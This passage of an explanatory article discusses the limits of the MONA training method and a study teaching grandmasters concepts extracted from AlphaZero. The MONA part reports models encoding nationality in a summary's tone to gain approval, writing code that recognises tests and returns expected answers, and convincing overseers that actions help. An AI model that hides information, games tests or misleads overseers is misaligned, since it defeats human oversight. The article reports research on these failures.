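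Approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The model again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because this led to better decisions and therefore more approval.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The model also has an incentive to convince the overseer that an action will help, even if it won't. This is a serious weakness if overseers are as easily convinced as the people in the study of everyday tasks.

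The evidence for MONA comes from two-step tasks and a toy grid. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient. They also give an example of its main drawback. AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA, because nobody would have approved it in advance.

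### Learning AlphaZero's reasons

Another approach is to help people understand the baffling moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person, but it can't explain its moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for ideas that strong players could learn.

Researchers studying the game-playing AI AlphaZero assumed that a plan has an underlying reason, which they called a concept, and that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers. They searched for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it contained something absent from human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples.

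The researchers tested the method on strategic themes that people already understand. Pushing the network's internal numbers slightly in a theme's direction made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a stated reason, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the choice change too.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the new concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages imply these scores:

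| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, though one by only a single puzzle. No group tried the second set without studying the first, so some of the gain may be due to easier puzzles. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than a particular concept. But they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

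In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where a black pawn attacks it by advancing to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, a square it could have reached in one move. Although the detour looks as wasteful as GPT-4's trip to the table with the red block, the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, which lets White sacrifice its queen several moves later and come out ahead. If the bishop had gone directly to e3, the same sacrifice would lose.

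The grandmaster who received this puzzle chose the direct move, but after seeing AlphaZero's calculations called the detour "clever" and explained its point. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because it let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rank such priorities differently and might need more examples.

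The method leaves out any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction or that the other AI system couldn't learn. It also takes a lot of experts' time. Chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules are complete and a strong program can test every line.

Teaching people in this way could reduce what is lost by training with MONA. Before the lesson, the grandmaster would probably have given the bishop's detour little approval, and a program trained with MONA would have learned to avoid it. After the lesson, the grandmaster could have approved the detour for the right reason. Neither study tested this kind of teaching together with MONA.
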